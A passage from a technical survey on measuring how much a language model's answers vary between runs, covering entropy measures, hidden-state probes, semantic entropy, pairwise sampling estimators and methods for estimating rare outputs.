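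Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes how entropy relates to variety of meaning, so an observer probably cannot correct for paraphrase by subtracting a fixed amount of entropy. They measured the average distance in meaning between pairs of runs, which is D with cosine distance between embeddings as d, and regressed it on entropy per token, controlling for length and task. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy went with an increase in distance of 0.69 on the logit scale for base models and 2.01 for fine-tuned ones. At an average entropy per token, though, the fine-tuned models' runs varied less in meaning than the base models' runs did.

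Cheng and colleagues say that their study is observational, and it does not explain why the slope changed. But the change means that a rule fitted before training to convert entropy into variety of meaning may be wrong afterwards. This is a problem because a monitor would need the rule during training.

The choice between total entropy and entropy per token also matters. When Gemma-3-12B wrote stories, fine-tuning cut the branching factor, a per-token measure, from 8.68 to 2.16 but raised the total entropy by 29%, because the fine-tuned model had fewer options at each token but wrote longer stories. Variety therefore fell by one measure and rose by the other, and neither measure separates differences in plot from differences in phrasing.

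### A lost fork in a long answer

Even if fine-tuning left the wording unchanged, random variation in the wording's surprisal could hide the loss of a fork. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens of wording, and the surprisal of each token is independent, with a mean of 0.5 bits and a standard deviation of 1 bit. The total then has a mean of 200 bits and a standard deviation of √400 × 1 = 20 bits. The average per token has a mean of 0.5 bits and a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, which looks like a precise measurement.

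Now suppose the text also contains one even fork between answers X and Y, which adds 1 bit, and further training removes it. The mean total falls from 201 bits to 200, a shift of one twentieth of the standard deviation. One run before and one run after would show nothing. To detect the shift at the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it), the number of runs needed in each condition is

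n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/1)² ≈ 6,300

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for that significance level and power. At 400 tokens each, this comes to about 2.5 million tokens before the training and as many again after it.

Comparing the answers takes far fewer runs. If the fork is intact, with two equally likely answers, the probability that ten runs all give the same answer is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, whereas they always agree if the fork is gone. Ten matching answers are strong evidence that the even split has disappeared, and even six would be significant at the 5% level, since their probability under an even split is 1/32. Fewer runs are enough because this comparison ignores the wording, whose variation accounts for nearly all the noise in the total.

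The more uneven a fork is, the harder it is to monitor by either method. A fork with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so detecting its loss from total surprisal would take about 28,500 runs per condition. Detecting it from the answers takes 29 runs that all give the same answer, which is enough to reject the old split at the 5% level because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

The figures depend on the assumed noise. If an observer summed next-token entropies that varied by only 0.5 bits per token, the number of runs for the even fork would drop to about 1,600. If the tokens of a run tended to be surprising or predictable together, as in the two-mode example, the total would vary more and the number of runs would rise. An observer who knew which token was the fork could avoid the problem by reading the entropy there, as with the change from model A to model C, but in free text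 the fork's position shifts with the wording.

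## The case that hidden states already encode the alternatives

Running a model many times shows how its answers vary, but a probe that reads the hidden states might give the same information after one run, or even before the first token of the answer. The prompt's hidden states determine D as long as the weights and sampling settings stay fixed, so the probe only has to approximate the function that maps those states to D.

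The function may not be simple. Later tokens can attend to every earlier position, so the relevant information may lie in many hidden states, while most probes read only one. Most probes are also linear, so their output depends on a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a simple probe can recover D.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that hidden states should reflect variation in a model's answers more directly than the truth of those answers. How much the answers vary depends only on the model and the prompt, whereas their truth depends on facts outside the model.

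What a probe learns about the distribution depends on its training labels. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains a linear probe at the last token of the prompt to predict how long the answer will be. Length varies from run to run, so the probe estimates a central value of the possible lengths. It could predict 200 tokens both for a prompt whose answers always have 200 tokens and for one whose answers have 100 or 300. To predict the spread of lengths, a probe would have to be trained on labels that measure it.

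An experiment in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. The paper trained small two-layer networks as probes on the hidden states from all layers and positions of a text in an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. The probes predicted the next token much better than chance, but did not clearly do so for later tokens. This is only indirect evidence about D, because a probe might detect that several outcomes are open even if it cannot predict which token will come where. The paper also warns that a powerful probe can fit quirks of its training data, or compute something from the hidden states that the model never computes. A monitor could still use such a probe if it worked on new prompts.

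### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues predict semantic entropy, the entropy over the meanings of sampled answers. Semantic entropy is closely related to D if d compares meanings. Both then depend only on the probabilities of the different meanings, and both are 0 if every run has the same meaning.

For each question, they have the model generate one answer by greedy decoding and store the hidden state at one layer and one token position. They then sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that minimizes the variation in scores within each group. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries into a probability that the question belongs to the high-entropy group. The training sets had 2,000 examples for short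 answers and 1,000 for long ones. The trained probe uses a single hidden state, so it doesn't require sampling more answers.

They tried taking that hidden state from two positions. One is the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so the probe needs only one forward pass. The other is the last token of the answer, just before the end-of-text marker.

Kossen and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini on short answers, and Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B on answers one sentence long. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open, and the models answered without any supporting passage. The researchers report results as AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen high-entropy question a higher score than a randomly chosen low-entropy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect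 ranking gives 1.

For short answers, probes at the end of the answer reached an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Probes at the end of the question did slightly worse. Later layers usually worked best for short answers, but for sentence-long answers the best layers were more often in the middle, probably because the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a long answer often concerns grammar.

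Some of this success may come from recognising types of question. Probes on Llama-2 7B scored very high on BioASQ, even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that yes/no questions explain this. Because such questions have few possible answers, they tend to have low semantic entropy, and a probe could score well just by detecting them.

A further test by Kossen and colleagues makes it less likely that this explains everything. They added TriviaQA's passages, which contain the answers, to Llama-2 7B's prompts, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had not been trained on prompts with passages, but its estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, fell too. This is good evidence that the probe responds to something connected with the variation itself. Adding a passage that does not contain the answer would be a useful control, since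 semantic entropy should then stay high.

The probe's target is coarser than D. It separates high semantic entropy from low, so variation could fall within the high group without changing the label, although the regression's predicted probability might still change. The labels can also miss rare alternatives. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 35% of cases, and the question then gets a semantic entropy of 0.

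Kossen and colleagues also tested how well the probes transfer to new tasks, this time at detecting wrong answers. They compared them with accuracy probes, which have the same form but are trained on labels of right and wrong. On question sets like those in training, the two did about equally well. When both were trained on one set and tested on the others, the semantic entropy probes did better for every model, by an average of 2.2 to 10.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100).

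Computing semantic entropy from ten new answers detected errors even more accurately than the probe did, but took about ten times as much computation. The transfer results suggest that the probes learned something general, but they do not directly show how well a probe estimates semantic entropy on an unfamiliar kind of question.

### Predicting whether two runs agree

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, come closer to predicting D itself. They try to predict the probability that two independent runs give the same answer, which is 1 − D under the 0-or-1 measure. They call the set of all continuations that lead to an answer its basin, and the set's total probability its mass. They hypothesize that one direction in the space of hidden states, the same for all questions, tracks how concentrated the mass is across basins before the model starts to answer.

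For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they sampled several solutions per problem and calculated the share of pairs that agreed. For two multiple-choice benchmarks, SafetyBench and BBQ (which tests social bias), they used the probabilities of the option labels, combined over different orders of the options. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token of 500 questions and tested it on others. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the measured agreement, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

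| Model (base version) | GSM8K | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.676 | 0.582 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.657 | 0.521 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.700 | 0.384 | 0.571 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.745 | 0.677 | 0.387 |

The GSM8K results are the most relevant, because the labels come from sampled runs and the model writes out a solution before its answer, so the first token's probabilities are little help in predicting how the answers are divided. Even so, given two new problems, the probe picked the one with more agreement among its sampled answers 75–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

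This is direct evidence that a linear reader can recover much about cross-trial divergence from one forward pass. It also limits the fixed-depth argument, which concerns an exact reader for every prompt. But the probe misorders about one pair in four, and ordering a pair correctly does not give the value of D. The probe might also rely partly on problem difficulty. If a model's answers vary more on problems with many steps, a probe that estimates the number of steps will often order two problems correctly even if the hidden state holds no trace of the alternative answers.

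Yu and colleagues also note that the expected probability mass of a run's answer equals the chance that two runs give the same answer. This applies the earlier estimate from a text's probability to answers, but the record of a run does not contain the answer's mass. If a probe could read that mass from the hidden states, one run would give an unbiased but noisy estimate of D.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026) trains a predictor for a quantity of this kind to speed up speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts text and the full model checks it. The check uses semantic probability, the total probability of all continuations with the same meaning. Estimating this by sampling would take too long during generation, so a predictor trained in advance estimates it from the hidden states. A two-dimensional plot of hidden states shows separate regions for different levels of semantic probability. This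 supports the idea that hidden states encode the information, but it does not show how accurately the predictor would measure D.

### Outcome distributions partway through a run

Semantic entropy and agreement each reduce the possible answers to one number. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, instead tried to predict the whole distribution of outcomes at every token of a reasoning text. They studied Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, and took their labels from Forking Paths Analysis, which restarts a run at each token and counts the final answers.

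In one of their examples, a bookseller makes a 10% profit on a book sold for 27.50, and the question asks for the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost price as 25.00 and then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss". Before the word "loss" (token 114), the correct answer still had substantial probability. After it, nearly all the probability was on a 3% loss, the answer the model gave.

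For the prediction experiment, they used ten questions from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with multiple-choice answers. They trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at a token from the hidden state at that token. The loss was the KL divergence,

KL(o ‖ q) = Σₐ o(a) log(o(a)/q(a))

where o is the outcome distribution from resampling and q is the probe's prediction. It is 0 if the two are equal and grows as they move apart. They then measured the loss at token positions that they had kept out of the training.

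The control was the same kind of probe trained on the hidden states of another model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, as it read Llama's text. Both models process the same words, but only Llama's hidden states help produce Llama's answers. If Llama's states predict its outcomes better than Gemma's do, they may contain information that the text does not.

| Prediction from | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's hidden states (layer 8) | 0.11 |
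| Gemma's hidden states (layer 8) | 0.19 |
| All probability on the majority answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

For a sense of scale, suppose the true outcome distribution is an even split between two answers. In natural logarithms, a prediction of 72% and 28% has a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 78% and 22% has a loss of 0.19. These predictions give D values of 0.40 and 0.34, compared with the true value of 0.5. Both probes worked best in the middle layers, around 6 to 10. In later layers, the loss stayed low for Llama but rose for Gemma.

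Zur and colleagues conclude that Llama's hidden states may carry information about its future answers beyond what is in the text. Gemma's results suggest that there is little of this extra information, because Gemma only read the text and its states still predicted Llama's answers almost as well. Compared with the uniform prediction, Llama's states reduced the loss by 1.42 and Gemma's by 1.34, about 94% as much. Compared with the majority baseline, Gemma's reduction was 89% of Llama's.

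Some of the remaining gap may also exist because Gemma is the smaller model. A larger or better model given the same text might have matched Llama's result. The probe on Gemma's states was also trained on Llama's outcome distributions, so the control shows what can be predicted from the text using information about where similar points in Llama's reasoning led. That is not quite the same as what can be learned from the text alone. If further training of Llama changed where the same text leads, the probe would still give its old prediction.

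The choice of test positions is a bigger limitation. The held-out tokens came from the same ten examples as the training tokens, and the outcome distribution often stays nearly constant for long stretches and then changes abruptly. In the bookselling example, a probe could be right almost everywhere by recognising whether a token comes before or after "loss" and predicting one learned distribution for each part. A probe on Gemma's hidden states could do this too, which is consistent with its low loss. Neither simple baseline tests for this, because neither uses the labels of neighbouring tokens.

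The experiment therefore does not show whether a probe could predict the outcome distribution for a new question. It also used only ten questions from one dataset and one 3-billion-parameter model, which is too small a sample to show how the result varies. Yu and colleagues' probe worked on new questions, but it predicted only how concentrated the answers were, and only at the end of the prompt.

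Zur and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. For a chosen answer, they collected 500 runs that ended in it and 500 that ended in another answer, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states during generation should steer the model towards the chosen answer. They tried starting the steering at each token of the original run and generated ten continuations each time. They measured steering success as the share of those continuations that gave the chosen answer, minus the answer's probability without steering.

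In the bookselling example, steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the word "loss" and hardly at all afterwards. Across token positions, steering success correlated with the answer's original probability at 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales, and the average correlation over four examples was 0.64. Steering therefore seems to work best before the model has committed to an answer.

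This is evidence that the hidden states have a causal role, which a probe alone cannot provide. But the method does not reduce the sampling needed to detect alternatives, because constructing the vector took 1,000 runs and every measurement took ten more. The vectors that best separated the two groups also came from the end of the text, where the answer had probably already appeared, so they may represent the answer itself more than a choice that is still open. In all four examples, the most common answer came up in only four to six of ten runs, so the correlation was not tested on questions that always get the same answer. Each example also has only a few abrupt changes, so its many token positions amount to far fewer independent observations.

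### Correctness is a different target

Many methods that read uncertainty from a single run predict whether its answer is correct, which is related to D but is not the same thing. Suppose a question has one right answer, which the model gives with probability c, and one wrong answer. Then D is 2c(1 − c). It is highest at c = 0.5 and equals 0.18 at both c = 0.9 and c = 0.1, although a good predictor of correctness should give those two cases very different scores.

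If a model is usually right, low D tends to go with correct answers, so a measure of one may appear to measure the other. This correlation fails when a model repeats the same mistake on every run, or when several answers are correct, as in the earlier case where training removes one of two good answers.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two targets can differ. Its uncertainty trace profiles follow three measures of uncertainty through a reasoning text: token entropy, a score based on the probability of the chosen token, and an estimate of how sensitive the model's prediction is to its weights. The paper calculates each measure for both the next token and the eventual answer, giving six series. Five features summarise each series: its average near the start, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely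 it follows a straight line. A classifier uses the resulting 30 features to predict whether the final answer is correct.

The experiments covered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The best AUROC was 0.807, for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, and the first 300 tokens alone gave 0.801. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the same model scored only 0.519, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of the features need gradients or additional passes through the model, so a record of the run does not contain them, but classifiers that used only entropy or only the probability of the chosen token reached up to 0.78.

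All of these runs used greedy decoding, so D was 0 for every question. The profiles therefore separated right from wrong answers among questions that had the same D. They might also predict how answers would vary at a higher temperature, but this experiment can't test that because it sampled no answers.

In one of their examples, the model seems to reach a point where it could have continued in either of two ways. Qwen 3 had to say "how much more likely" one result of rolling a die was than another, and considered both the difference between the probabilities and their ratio. In the run with the wrong answer, uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times its local average where the model chose the ratio. In the other run, where the question used a different name and die, uncertainty peaked where the model chose the difference. The peak marks a point worth examining, but finding out how often the model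 would have taken the other reading requires sampling continuations from there.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) also tries to predict correctness, using a method that needs no labels. The method starts from words that express doubt or certainty and finds the directions in a model's hidden states that promote those words later in the text. These directions fall into four categories: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The method then measures how closely the hidden state at the marker that ends the reasoning aligns with these directions. The overall score is this alignment multiplied by the average token entropy of the reasoning.

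Across four benchmarks and three models with up to 31 billion parameters, the score predicted errors with an average AUROC of 71.1 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. Token count alone reached 68.6, because wrong answers tend to come after longer reasoning. Braun and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among responses of similar length. The AUROC of token count fell to 52.4, while that of their score fell by only 1.8 points.

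This experiment only compares the U-Space score with semantic entropy as a competing method, so the result does not show whether the score tracks variation between runs. Tracking it would also be harder because the score is computed from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, when the run has already followed one of the possible paths. Braun and colleagues made models hesitate on simple questions by adding the doubt directions to their hidden states. This shows that the directions affect how a model expresses doubt, but a model can express the same doubt in every run, or give different answers across runs without expressing doubt in any of them.

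In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues compare a score computed from hidden states with sampled variation. For each token, they measure how similar each layer's hidden state is to the last layer's, and find the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. The token's score combines how stable the similarity is before the bend with how steeply it rises afterwards. A weighted sum over the tokens gives the score for the whole answer.

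On Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this score predicted correctness better than semantic entropy. For example, its AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions was 83.67, against 75.09 for semantic entropy. But the correlation between the score and semantic entropy ranged from 0.014 to 0.135 across six models and four question sets. Even at the highest correlation, a linear fit on one would explain less than 2% of the variance in the other.

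Bu and colleagues see the weak correlation as a strength, because the two measures could complement each other. But for anyone measuring D, it is a warning that a hidden-state score can be good at finding errors and still barely track how the answers vary. The correlation captures only linear relationships, and noise in the sampled estimates of semantic entropy would lower it. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, though, since Kossen and colleagues could predict similar estimates from hidden states.

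It is also unclear how much the path through the layers reveals about uncertainty in general. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, converted the hidden state after each layer into probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions. Across five models and eleven datasets, these probabilities followed very similar paths for certain and uncertain answers. The probability of the eventual answer rose abruptly at about the same layers in both cases, although it ended somewhat lower for uncertain answers.

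They counted an answer as uncertain if it was wrong, so this negative result is also about correctness. Models did tend to settle on wrong answers at slightly later layers, and nearly all of these correlations were positive, though most were below 0.3. The result counts against simple detectors that use only the timing or shape of this path, but not against probes such as those of Kossen and colleagues, which look for a pattern in the content of a hidden state.

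Yu and colleagues offer an explanation of why correctness and the probability a model gives an answer are easy to confuse as probe targets. They trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the hidden state at the end of each answer. In one training set, the model gave the correct answers more probability than the wrong ones, and in another it gave them less. The labels marked the correct answers in both sets. On the same new questions, probes trained on the first set picked correct answers better than a simple baseline, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and probes trained on the second set did worse than the baseline. Probes that only learned to rank wrong answers by their probability could still pick out correct ones, and they beat the baseline on two of the three question sets.

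This suggests that probes for correctness partly measure how probable an answer is under the model, so some of them may be more relevant to the distribution than their labels imply. But these probes rank the answers to a question without estimating the mass of each. If a model gives its two answers masses of 0.9 and 0.1 on one question and 0.55 and 0.45 on another, a probe could rank both pairs perfectly, although D is 0.18 for the first question and 0.495 for the second.

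## Measuring differences by sampling several continuations

An observer who can run the model again can measure D directly instead of inferring it from one record. The procedure is to fix the prompt and sampling settings, generate n independent runs, choose a measure of difference d, and average it over every pair of runs:

D̂ = Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) / [n(n − 1)/2]

where the sum covers each pair once. This average is an unbiased estimate of D for any n of at least 2. The method needs no hidden states or token probabilities, so it also works on a model that people can reach only through an API. It costs n times as much generation as a single answer, and the result has sampling error. The pairs also overlap, so the 45 pairs from ten runs carry much less information than 45 separate pairs would.

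### Ten answers in three groups

Suppose ten runs give one answer five times, a second answer three times and a third answer twice.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the groups | −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) | 1.485 bits |
| Plug-in chance of disagreement | 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) | 0.62 |
| Pairwise estimate of D | 31 differing pairs out of 45 | 0.689 |

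The plug-in figure treats the observed shares as the true probabilities. It is the chance of getting two different answers when drawing one of the ten runs at random, putting it back and drawing again. One time in ten, the second draw is the same run as the first, so the answers must match. This makes the plug-in figure too low on average, and dividing by 0.9 corrects it from 0.62 to 0.689. For n runs, the correction multiplies the figure by n/(n − 1), which doubles it for two runs but raises it by only about 1% for a hundred.

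The pairwise estimate is unbiased but still noisy. If the true probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its standard error would be about 0.10 with ten runs and 0.03 with a hundred. Ten runs are enough to distinguish a prompt with scattered answers from one with a fixed answer, but not a D of 0.6 from a D of 0.7.

The estimated entropy of the groups is also too low on average, and no simple factor corrects it. Entropy is not a polynomial in the probabilities, so counts alone cannot give an unbiased estimate of it. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes an entropy estimator for small samples, states that unbiased estimators of discrete entropy do not exist in general.

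*Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives a standard approximate correction for entropy, which adds (M − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits for M observed groups. In the example, this raises the entropy by 0.144 bits to 1.630. But three groups can have at most log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so either the sample missed a fourth answer or the correction is too large. For this reason, D is easier to estimate than entropy, although entropy is the more common measure.

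### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers need grouping before anyone can count them. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2023, groups them by meaning. Its best-known test is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper aims to detect confabulations, which it defines as wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next.

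The method samples ten answers at temperature 1, with top-p 0.9 and only the 50 most likely tokens available at each step. Another language model, GPT-3.5, then judges whether one answer entails another in the context of the question. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are grouped together when the question asks for the capital of France. To save comparisons, the program checks each new answer against only the first member of each existing group. This assumes that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C, which may not hold for a model's judgements.

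The last step estimates the probability p(c) of each group c and computes

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

In the main version, p(c) is the summed probability of the sampled answers in the group, adjusted for length and rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups add up to 1. The discrete version instead uses the share of sampled answers in each group, as in the example with ten answers. It performed about as well as the main version.

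The weights in this formula are easy to get wrong. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) found that the code for the 2023 version averaged −log p(c) with equal weight for every group. That would be correct only if the groups were drawn at random from p(c). For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, equal weights give 1.74 bits, while the entropy is 0.47 bits.

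Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 400 test questions from each of five sets, without supporting passages. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without the grouping step reached 0.691, and a classifier they trained on hidden states to predict correctness reached 0.687, so most of semantic entropy's advantage probably comes from ignoring differences in wording. The models all date from 2023, and current ones may give different figures.

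Because this tests correctness, it counts repeated mistakes against the method, which Farquhar and colleagues say cannot detect them. This is not a fault when measuring D, since continuations that all repeat the same mistake do have a semantic entropy of zero.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared entropy estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples, for five models with up to 12 billion parameters. The plug-in estimates were too low on average. The errors were largest on BioASQ, whose questions can have up to 15 reference answers, with a mean squared error between 1.64 and 2.04 depending on the model.

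Their correction reduced this to between 0.69 and 0.83. It builds on an idea from ecology: if many species appear only once in a survey, many more probably remain unseen. If k groups appear among n answers and f₁ of the groups contain a single answer, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of groups is kn/(n − f₁). The 5-3-2 sample has no single-answer groups, so the estimate stays at three. McCabe and colleagues note that the reference value of 100 samples also tends to be too low, so the real errors may be larger. Grouping mistakes can instead raise the entropy, as when a judge puts paraphrases in separate groups.

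### A token entropy of zero with scattered answers

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports what looks like a clear case of sampling finding variation that token probabilities miss. The half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B chose option D in a four-option question about how a passage continues, and the mean token entropy of its answer was 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, with an entropy of 1.922 bits. Only one of the ten pairs of samples matches, so the pairwise estimate of D, the probability that two runs give different answers, is 0.9. With four options the true value cannot exceed 0.75, so an unbiased estimate from five runs can be too high by at least 0.15.

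The two results cannot describe the same distribution. Mudgal reports that each token in these short answers had a probability above 0.999. The samples used temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. When the most likely token has a probability that high, a top-p of 0.95 discards every other token, so five samples would all be D.

Neither averaging the entropy over all the tokens in an answer nor including only the 20 most likely tokens seems to explain the mismatch. Averaging dilutes the entropy of a single choice, but by the chain rule, the next-token entropies along a run must add up, on average, to at least the entropy of the final answer. Spread over the maximum of 128 tokens, 1.922 bits is still 0.015 per token, not 0.000. The 20 most likely tokens would include an answer letter that comes up in a fifth of samples.

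A better explanation, given the token counts, is that the five samples probably came from a different prompt or stopping rule than the single answers, and the program then extracted a letter from each longer text. The single answers took between 2 and 120 tokens, while the method with five samples typically used about 640 tokens per question, or five times the 128-token limit. If the model nearly always stopped after a short answer, the samples should have stopped there too. Mudgal does not reconcile the two figures, so this explanation is an inference.

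If that explanation is right, the example is poor evidence that token entropy misses variation in the runs it comes from. Recording the entropy of every token in the same five runs would be an easy way to check the explanation. The wider results are also mixed. Sending questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model gave the best accuracy in 13 of 35 comparisons, while the small model's single answer was best in 11. Each comparison used only 20 to 50 questions. One small model, Gemma3-1B, gave consistent answers that were often wrong, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and gave the method little basis for choosing which questions to send to the larger model.

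### The choice of measure

Letters are easy to compare, but the result for longer answers can depend on how they are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues print three answers to a question about the launch of a television service. One gives the year 1998 and two give the date 1 October 1998. Their judge put the year and the date in separate groups, so two of the three pairs differ and the pairwise estimate of D is 0.67. A judge that grouped all three together would give an estimate of 0. Neither grouping is wrong in general, because only some users need the exact date.

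Grouping also treats answers as either the same or different. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, instead score a whole set of responses with a second language model. Their Decan metric is based on how surprising one response remains after that model has processed the others. They put the n responses one after another in the scoring model's context and compute the surprisal of the last one in bits per byte. Averaging over random orders gives aₙ. The score is

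Decan = C × aₙ

where C measures coherence. If the responses average h bits per byte when the scoring model processes each of them alone, C is 2^(−h). Without this factor random characters would count as highly diverse, since no amount of earlier noise helps to predict more noise.

The first nine responses help the scoring model predict the tenth because they show what the sampled model tends to write. The metric can therefore detect shared templates or themes that nobody specified in advance. Because the responses are independent draws, the first nine would not help if the scoring model already had the sampled model's exact distribution. The metric responds to the kind of narrowing discussed here, since the score fell at every stage of further training of the open model OLMo-2-7B.

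Khoriaty and colleagues checked the metric on McDiv, a benchmark of human-written response sets with high or low diversity. On the part of the benchmark where the metric did best, the best threshold classified 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for a measure based on sentence embeddings. The result can also depend on the scoring model. In one test, they compared coherent responses built around three ideas with scrambled versions. The coherent set scored higher than the scrambled one with GPT-2 (0.26 against 0.19) but lower with Qwen2.5-3B (0.19 against 0.29). The researchers suggest that the stronger model recognised the template behind the scrambled text.

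Decan and D also measure different kinds of variety. If a model chooses evenly among three ideas, two runs differ with probability 0.67, no matter how many runs the observer collects. But the first nine responses probably include all three ideas, so the tenth is not very surprising to the scoring model and aₙ is low. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore recommend showing the whole curve from a₁ to aₙ in such cases. Comparing a model before and after training requires the same scoring model, number of responses and grouping rule both times.

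### Rare outcomes

D says little about outcomes that are rare. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds only about 0.002 to it, even if that answer is the one that matters most. The number of runs needed to see such an outcome follows from the chance of missing it every time. With probability p per run, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so seeing it at least once with 95% probability requires

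n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this is 2,995 runs. By the same formula, if n runs contain no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 runs without a case show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100,000 runs.

Importance sampling can reduce these numbers. The observer samples from an altered distribution q in which the outcome is more common, then gives each run the weight p(y)/q(y) to correct for the change. If a 1-in-1,000 outcome appears in half of the runs from q, those runs have an average weight of 0.002, and 0.5 × 0.002 recovers the original probability of 0.001. The weights are easy to compute for continuations of a prompt, because the model supplies the probability of every text it produces.

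*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) uses this approach to estimate semantic entropy. While the model writes a new answer, the method lowers the probability of tokens that would bring it close in meaning to an earlier one. Across four sets of questions, this produced more distinct meanings from the same number of samples. But the samples are no longer independent draws from the model, so the estimate depends on the importance weights, which Park and Cho warn can make it very noisy when q is far from p.

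For much rarer outputs, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The randomness in their setting comes from the prompt, whose tokens are drawn independently at random, rather than from repeated runs of one prompt. The model always picks its most likely token, and the methods estimate how often it picks a given target token. Wu and Hilton chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and established the true values with 2³² random prompts. They allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to produce the target except very rarely.

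One group of methods used importance sampling to search for prompts that trigger the token. The other, activation extrapolation, estimated the token's probability from the hidden states of sampled prompts. Its main version splits each final hidden state into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different prompts, turning 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both groups beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better than extrapolation. Extrapolation is especially relevant here because it can use the internal records of many runs to estimate the probability of an outcome that occurred in none of them.

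A later comparison, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), found weaknesses in both methods. The search often finds no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Recombination tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts may still be dependent. Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a total probability of 10⁻⁹, and each stage is common enough to sample. Their method keeps the hidden states closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold.

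The copies come from a fitted approximation to the distribution of hidden states, so errors in the fit carry over into the estimate. In tests on the same kind of small models, the new method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The experiments did not include estimating the probability of a whole rare answer from a large model, which would be much harder.

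*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from ordinary evaluations. For each test query, it takes the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to the highest of these probabilities to predict the maximum over the far larger number of queries in deployment. This works only if the test queries represent the rare, dangerous end of real use, and the paper proposes testing that assumption for each forecast.

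### Checking whether an alternative is gone

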